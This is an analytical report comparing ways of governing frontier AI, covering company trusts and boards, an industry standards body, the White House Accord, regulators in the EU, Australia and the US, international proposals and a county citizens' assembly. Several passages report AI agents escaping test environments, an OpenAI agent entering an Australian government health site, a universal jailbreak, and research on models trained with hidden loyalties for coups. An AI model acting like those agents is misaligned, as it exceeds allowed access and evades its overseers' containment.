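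Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, is also a trustee. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October. He filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, so the trust remained one short of its intended five members.

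None of the four made their name in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experienced outsiders may be good at choosing directors, but they would need help to tell whether the company had tested a model properly.

The trust's power over the company's board depends on whether it fills the seats it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. This left it without a majority, with three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The shareholder-elected directors included Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break ties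 unless he had a conflict of interest.

Critics have also long asked who can overrule the trustees. In 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disclosed a "failsafe" that allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing more about these rules. Later, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

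The planned share sale changes who could overrule the trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder will have one vote on how to use it. Other employees will get another class of shares that can vote on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is well protected against new investors who want faster profits, but poorly against the founders.

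There is a case for some kind of override, since trustees who pick their own successors could otherwise make serious mistakes with nobody to correct them. But Anthropic's leaders are among the people the trust is supposed to hold to the company's mission, and they also keep a role in choosing directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

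Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former trustee, is now Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his judgement as a trustee. However, a trust that bars its members from owning shares can still leave them with a financial reason to stay on good terms with management, unless it also makes them wait before taking a job at the company.

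Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but say it operates in "near-total opacity". The public doesn't know, for example, whether the trustees supported Anthropic's decision to abandon its pledge on safeguards, opposed it and lost, or had no say.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board has used the ultimate power that Anthropic's trust holds but has not used. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no right to choose the directors.

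On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Five days after the removal, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left.

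Helen Toner, one of the three, gave examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The new board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

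The directors were legally independent, and they sacked Altman when few boards answerable to investors would have tried. But the company could not function without its employees, most of whom supported him. Either commercial pressure defeated a conscientious board, or the staff corrected a rash decision. The directors' silence, whatever their reasons, made the second interpretation easier to believe at the time. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, because the directors they elect could sack Dario Amodei but could not make his staff stay.

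In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The structure it adopted that October gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

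OpenAI made these commitments to two public officials, so breaking them would be riskier than abandoning a voluntary policy. At first, though, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. As part of the settlement, OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would not sit on the company's board. The committee does not publish its decisions. Just Security's essayist complains that it did not stop OpenAI from adding mental-health features to ChatGPT, even though former employees and others had warned of privacy and medical risks.

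### Testing the companies' designs

Yoshino and Lemos use their experience at Meta to list conditions that an overseer should meet. It should have binding power over some decisions and receive public replies to its non-binding advice. It should choose its own members, who should come from many parts of the world and serve fixed, staggered terms that end early only for misconduct. Its funding should be irrevocable, and it should judge the company by standards that managers can't change when those standards become inconvenient. It should also publish its reasons and have a duty to act within a defined remit.

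They cite their fellow Board member Suzanne Nossel on the importance of enforcement. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that sets out principles for Claude, but Nossel objects that it has no enforcement mechanism and recognises no rights for Claude's users.

| Condition | Google's council | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding power | None | Over individual posts | Elects most directors | Elects all directors and can halt releases |
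| Control of membership | Google chose the members | The Board recruits its own | Trustees choose, after consulting Anthropic | Directors choose their successors |
| Financial independence | No fund of its own | A separate trust, but only Meta contributes | Trustees hold no shares | Owns a large stake in the company |
| Standard outside managers' control | None | Human rights law | Public purpose in the company's charter | Charitable mission, which state officials can enforce |
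| Published reasons | Never met | Yes | No | No |

The Oversight Board does best on this list, which two of its members wrote, but it has the least power over its company's main business. The bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI could replace a chief executive, but they explain much less of what they do. Trustees may need privacy when they discuss board candidates, but they could still report each year whether the company consulted them on major releases and whether it followed their advice.

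Anthropic's trust also falls short on terms of office and geography. Its trustees serve only one year at a time, so one who upset her colleagues could soon lose her place, and all four work for American institutions. OpenAI's Foundation has a stake in the company that makes it less dependent on annual donations from it, but the stake loses value if a safety decision hurts the company's prospects.

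These conditions mainly test for independence and openness. A board could satisfy them all and still lack the skill to recognise a dangerous model, so the question Schuett and his co-authors ask about resources is also necessary. An overseer of frontier AI would need its own technical staff, or outside evaluators who reported to it directly.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A board inside one company can't stop a competitor from releasing a less safe model, and Anthropic cited competition when it abandoned its pledge. Common standards could remove part of that excuse. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Most of the body's board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and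 open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, but Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computers and highly paid staff.

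OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

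*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

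The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. According to 李, the planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners think it lacks the resources to keep up. Membership rules and enforcement powers were also unsettled, and the reports do not describe a firm funding arrangement.

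Candidates under discussion for senior posts include former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's several roles reflect how few people have both technical knowledge and oversight experience, and they would make it harder to present the authority as separate from the companies' existing bodies.

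Competitors worry that the largest developers will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. The current plan would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though they could become subject to the standards once their models were capable enough. They might avoid some early burdens but would have little say in the rules that later applied to them. Google can also afford an expensive test more easily than a smaller rival can, even if the test is fair.

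### What FINRA owes to the government regulator above it

The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members. Firms that sell shares and bonds to the American public must generally join. FINRA examines their records and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. Its examiners know the trade better than most civil servants would, and brokers, rather than taxpayers, fund it.

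FINRA can do this because of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. Federal law requires brokers to register with the SEC and makes it nearly compulsory for them to join a body like FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can inspect FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from putting a firm out of business without the government's approval.

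The planned authority would copy the industry's part of this arrangement but have no equivalent of the SEC. A developer that disliked a test result could leave, and no agency could force it to return or check whether the authority had been lenient with its founders. The Council on Foreign Relations article considers a body modelled on FINRA reasonable if it reports to the SEC, so it does not endorse a version without a government supervisor.

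Even with a supervisor, industry funding can distort judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this problem to the one at credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the public members' interests may shift towards the industry over time. The article proposes funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

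The comparison with finance has other weaknesses. Unlike FINRA's inspectors, an AI tester might discover a national-security secret, such as a new way to attack a power grid, and become a target for foreign spies. Brokers' accounts follow established rules, but there is no settled science for measuring how dangerous a model is. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards.

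A private standards body can sometimes work without a regulator if others demand its approval. American insurers set up what became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers and buyers looked for it. The insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests because they paid for fire damage. An AI standards body would be more credible if insurers or large customers had similar power over it, but the reported plan puts the developers in charge.

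Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. His concern is reasonable if a president could use an AI agency to reward friends and punish critics. It supports insulating the regulator from the president, but it doesn't show that the industry can do without a regulator. Amodei himself had called in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

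### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The signatories promised that these committees would be independent. The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

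Promising a safety committee adds little at companies that already have one. OpenAI has a safety committee, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard. The promise could matter more at a company without one, because named directors would then be responsible for asking about safety and would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

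These committees would still depend on whoever elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so even a director with no other tie to the company could lose her seat for opposing him. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation at least do not leave the power to elect directors to the chief executive alone. The accord would offer similar protection only if its signatories also agreed to limit who could remove committee members and to publish the committees' objections when management overruled them.

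## The case for elected governments and their regulators

Shareholders or trustees elect the directors of an AI company, and most people its models could harm are neither. Many of them can vote for a government, though, and governments have powers over companies that no trustee or standards body has. A government can order a developer to hand over its test results, fine it for refusing and forbid it to sell a model. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of government, calls protecting citizens a government's first responsibility and insists that governments have the power to close the gap in AI oversight.

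An incident in Australia shows why the power to compel disclosure matters. An OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. An official review then recommended that Australia consider requiring incident reports by set deadlines. Without such a law, a government can do little more than object when a company reports an incident late.

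Voters can also dismiss a government that handles AI badly. No outsider can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg from Meta.

### Equal standing

Dictatorships can compel companies too, so force alone doesn't give a government the right to decide. The philosopher Thomas Christiano tries to explain what does in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People who live under the same laws can't each have the laws they prefer. They disagree about which laws are just, and each person's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests she knows best, usually her own. If a few people decide for everyone, the rest can expect the decisions to neglect their interests, and they can see that their judgement counts for less.

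Christiano concludes that giving people an equal say in common decisions is the only way of treating them as equals that everyone can recognise as equal treatment. In his view, a citizen who disobeys a democratic law because she thinks it is mistaken puts her own judgement above that of her equals. This explains what could give anyone authority over others, whereas Estlund asks why expertise would. However, he argues that a majority has no authority to take away a minority's votes or basic liberties. He wants citizens to choose society's aims and experts to help work out how to achieve them.

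People already disagree about who should choose the aims of AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. She objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. He may be right about the trade-off, but on Christiano's view that would not entitle him to make it for everyone else.

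Real elections are a crude way to decide AI policy, though, because a voter chooses one candidate for every issue at once and may care more about prices or immigration than about AI. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The federal government has instead favoured voluntary commitments and speed. Christiano's argument also doesn't extend to people in other countries, since someone in Kenya can't vote out an American president whose decisions affect the models she uses.

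### How a legislature controls an agency that knows more than it does

Few legislators could set a safety test for a frontier model, so they would have to delegate the work to an agency, which would create a principal-agent problem. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American administrative law, which governs such agencies, deals with this problem.

Control begins with the statute that gives an agency its powers. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the courts expect it to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. An instruction to stop models from helping untrained people make biological weapons would give judges much more to check than an instruction to make AI beneficial. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This keeps agencies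 closer to what Congress wrote, but it could make it harder for them to respond to changes in AI. If a law defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and developers then found a method that needed less, the agency might have to wait for Congress to amend the definition.

An agency must also give reasons for its decisions, and judges can examine those reasons without being experts. In 1981, for example, the US road-safety agency scrapped a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the decision two years later because the agency had found fault with automatic belts and then dropped the whole rule, without explaining why it did not simply require airbags. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. The agency must defend a decision with the reasons it had at the time and can't come up with new ones for the court.

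Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from the public. Caputo thinks this improves decisions as well as their legitimacy, because the people a rule affects often know things the agency doesn't. For instance, a hospital might know which safety restrictions on a model would stop its staff from researching infections.

Finally, politicians can influence who runs an agency. In the United States the president nominates its leaders and the Senate confirms them. For about ninety years Congress could also protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. Congress can still cut an agency's budget or question its leaders in public, but it can no longer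 protect them from being fired for displeasing the president.

These controls are better at catching carelessness than error. A court can see that an agency ignored half of the evidence, but an agency that considers all of it and reaches the wrong conclusion will probably win its case. Writing reasons, taking comments and hearing appeals also often takes years, while AI models change within months.

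### When officials may delegate to AI systems

One way to speed up the work is to let AI systems do some of it. Caputo mainly asks when that would be acceptable. He answers by treating an AI system much like an agency, since both are more capable than their overseers at some tasks and may pursue something other than what their overseers want.

Caputo would let an AI system propose the point at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation, if people had given it a clear principle and an accountable person could reject the result. The system might also decide where to send red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its flaws, though people would have to approve any large shift. In both cases it would have to explain its reasoning. He suggests that people may need to keep closer control of more serious matters, such as thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous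 AI. He describes his analysis as preliminary and notes that American administrative law is in upheaval.

The boundary Caputo draws could be hard to maintain, because nobody will find a critical risk in a model that never triggers a full evaluation. An AI system's reasons are also a weaker safeguard than an official's. Officials who hide their motives leave emails and can be made to testify, whereas a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo replies that researchers who study models' internal workings may eventually see more of an AI system's reasoning than anyone can see of an official's. Even if they do, regulators will face a conflict of interest that he doesn't discuss. The companies they oversee make the most capable systems, so a regulator might have to ask one developer's model how strictly to test that developer.

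### Brussels, Canberra and Washington

Of the three overseers compared here, the European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

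Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. The AI Act requires both. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents to the office, but that it lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press.

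The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect this in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The case would test a gap in the AI Act, which exempts research. These agents escaped during internal testing, so the Commission might have to argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their own research.

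European voters have real but remote democratic control over the Commission. They can't remove a commissioner directly, but the European Parliament approves the Commission and can dismiss all of it at once. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or change the Commission's fines.

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate to create a frontier AI regulator. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Each duty follows a recommendation from a parliamentary committee, so legislators had some influence before the government drafted a bill.

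Most of the difficult choices are still open. As Piper Alderman notes, the government has not defined a frontier AI company or a reportable incident, and promises only "significant penalties". It has also agreed to explore limits on how officials could use a company's incident reports against it. Companies will report fewer incidents if they expect a fine each time, but generous protection could let a company escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it first.

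In the United States, by contrast, President Trump created a task force in October called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. The Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that its mission includes keeping America in the lead. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders told companies they would not tolerate incidents being reported late, and that one of them would build a system for receiving these reports. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

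On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the voluntary promises easier to check but don't give anyone the power to enforce them.

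| | European Commission | Australia's proposed regulator | US Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Planned legislation | The president's decision and a charter |
| Power to demand information | Yes | Yes, if parliament agrees | Only through agencies its members lead |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | "Significant", amount undecided | None of its own |
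| Answers to | European Parliament and EU courts | Undecided | The president and his chief of staff |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Questions to developers, with formal proceedings reportedly near | Announcement | Deadlines for voluntary commitments |

One member of the Force, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several of the companies whose relations with the government he now helps to manage. Austin suspects that the administration could approve the kinds of cooperation it likes and threaten companies that agreed to slow down with antitrust enforcement. There is no proof that Ferguson has used the investigation this way. But if the FTC dropped the investigation, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had been weak or the companies had cooperated in other matters.

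### Staff and political control

Virkkunen's remark about the press supports a common objection, that governments know too little about AI to oversee it. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so the problem isn't limited to governments. Governments can also hire experts. Gadinis recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

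However, the institute relies on developers' consent, and in 2026 it also needed the US government's. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving it early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Britain's skilled testers had no right to test models. The Commission does have that right, but it has struggled to learn what happened. Australia's plan is sensible in this respect because it would pair a regulator with legal powers and an institute with technical staff.

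Political control is a harder problem. Gadinis reviews several American proposals, including a new cabinet agency and an office that could block a model's release, and complains that each would leave final authority with an official whom the president can fire at will. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a later example, a Justice Department task force that can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. This may prevent duplicated work, as the department intends, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a prosecution.

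As an alternative, Gadinis recommends the model used for international accounting standards. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and he calls it a "club" for its first quarter of a century. Reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry in 2001. The board's members now work full-time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use them.

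This is a better design than a body run by the developers, but it depended on governments. By Gadinis's own account, the club reformed because the SEC would not otherwise recognise its rules. Companies follow the standards because governments oblige them to. An independent board could write tests for AI models without taking orders from a president, but would still need public authorities to make developers take the tests. His objection also applies mainly to the United States, since other countries can still protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal.

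### AI-enabled coups

Strong regulators could add to a different danger, that of a leader using AI to seize power, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing power illegally has needed many people to help, and those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

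Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him and obey illegal orders. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that an army later buys, and inspectors might not find it. Or a few people at the leading AI project could reserve for their own use systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

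The argument depends on a forecast that AI will become able to replace people in these roles. If the forecast is right, the argument counts against leaving executives to oversee themselves, but also against giving one government office access to every model and control over every release. An official with those powers could reserve the most capable systems for the president. The co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several institutions. A legislature could share oversight in the same way, by giving courts, a parliamentary committee and more than one agency access to the same information as the main regulator.

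### Calls for joint oversight

Even a well-designed national regulator has a reason to be lenient if its government is competing with others. Austin quotes an FTC official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." Cross-border enforcement also causes friction. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. Supporters of joint oversight reply that common rules would make each government less afraid of falling behind if it regulates strictly.

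On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-one countries support it, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), and the president of the European Commission also signed it. The signatories want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), is for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

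The statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not call for a pause in development. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The day after the launch, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *AI*, on the Greek news site enikos.gr, he would leave the new body's link to the UN undecided so that nobody rejects the idea for that reason alone. But the IAEA needs governments' consent to inspect, and when it reports a violation to the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the response.

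About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, made a narrower proposal in an open letter on 13 October. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually publish. In the meantime, they want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential threat. But containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, so a government could agree with him and still adopt much of the letter's proposals.

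Governments have been slow to turn such calls into obligations. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). In November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, instead obtained a pledge from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, but a French safety group complained that the pledge lacked enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

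The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block the agreement.

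## The case for giving ordinary people a say

A G20 agreement on AI would affect billions of people who had no part in negotiating it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary, when it should also help decide.

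Supporters of public participation give four main reasons: those affected by a decision have a claim to be heard, users notice harms that specialists miss, people accept decisions more readily if they took part in them, and people picked by lottery have no career or funding at stake. Each reason could hold without the others, and they justify different amounts of power. A good survey might satisfy a claim to be heard, for instance, but would do little to make people feel they had shared in a decision.

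### From lottery to report

Supporters most often recommend citizens' assemblies. The best-documented one on AI in the past two years met in spring 2026 in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. Local journalists had found that city officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council then voted 3–1 to let an assembly propose rules for the county's own use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat led the effort.

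An assembly starts with a sponsor who sets the question and, ideally, promises to respond to its report. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* explains that the Snohomish council agreed in advance to receive the proposals and respond to them. The council did not promise to adopt any.

The lottery has two stages. The organisers in Snohomish posted 15,000 invitations to addresses from voter and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand through social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. They then drew a group from those who replied that resembled the county in age, gender, background and place of residence. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members, each of whom received $500 and free childcare. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still gives the planned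 number of about 40, but its total of just over 1,000 hours of work fits 29 people working about 40 hours each.

Organisers adjust the draw because a simple lottery can leave minorities out. With 29 places, it would miss a group that makes up 10% of the population about 5% of the time (0.9^29), and a group that makes up 2% more than half the time (0.98^29). Quotas correct this for the traits that organisers think to measure, but they can't correct for willingness to take part, and people who will give up three weekends to discuss AI may differ from those who ignore the invitation.

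Members then learn about the subject. The Snohomish speakers included computer scientists, a law professor, executives of AI companies and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway. Members questioned them, broke into small groups with trained facilitators, and acted out scenes such as a heart-attack victim calling an automated operator that was slow to understand. They put draft proposals on the classroom walls, where others added comments on sticky notes.

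On the last day they voted anonymously by phone, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block a proposal. Thirty-five passed. Among other things, members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and wanted humans always to make the final decisions. A proposal that AI should help employees and not replace whole departments got 79%, one vote short if everyone voted. The final report still listed it, along with several dozen others that won more than half the votes.

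The assembly's members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). The council does not appear to have turned any of the proposals into law by early December.

### Whether being affected gives people a claim

Christiano argues for democracy on the grounds that people who live under common rules should have an equal say in them. This is also the simplest argument for public participation in governing AI. A Kenyan who uses an American model can't vote in American elections, but a global assembly would enter her in the same lottery for seats as an American.

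A chance of being drawn for an assembly is worth less than a vote, though. If an assembly drew 1,000 members from the world's roughly eight billion people, each person would have about a one in eight million chance of a seat. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that giving such a body the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. They did not choose the members, can't dismiss them, and may disagree with them despite sharing their demographic traits. A woman in Nairobi who disagrees with the Kenyan woman in the assembly has no more control over the outcome than if a panel of scientists had decided.

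Landemore would combine assemblies with local referendums where possible, so that everyone else could vote too. The Snohomish method avoids Lafont's objection differently, by leaving the decision to an elected council. Being affected is therefore a good reason to give people a hearing, but a weaker reason to give binding power to the few chosen by lottery.

### What users notice

When the Snohomish members saw a list of the AI tools their county already used, one group was surprised to find a program that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. They worried about bias and about what would happen if the program ever replaced the operators.

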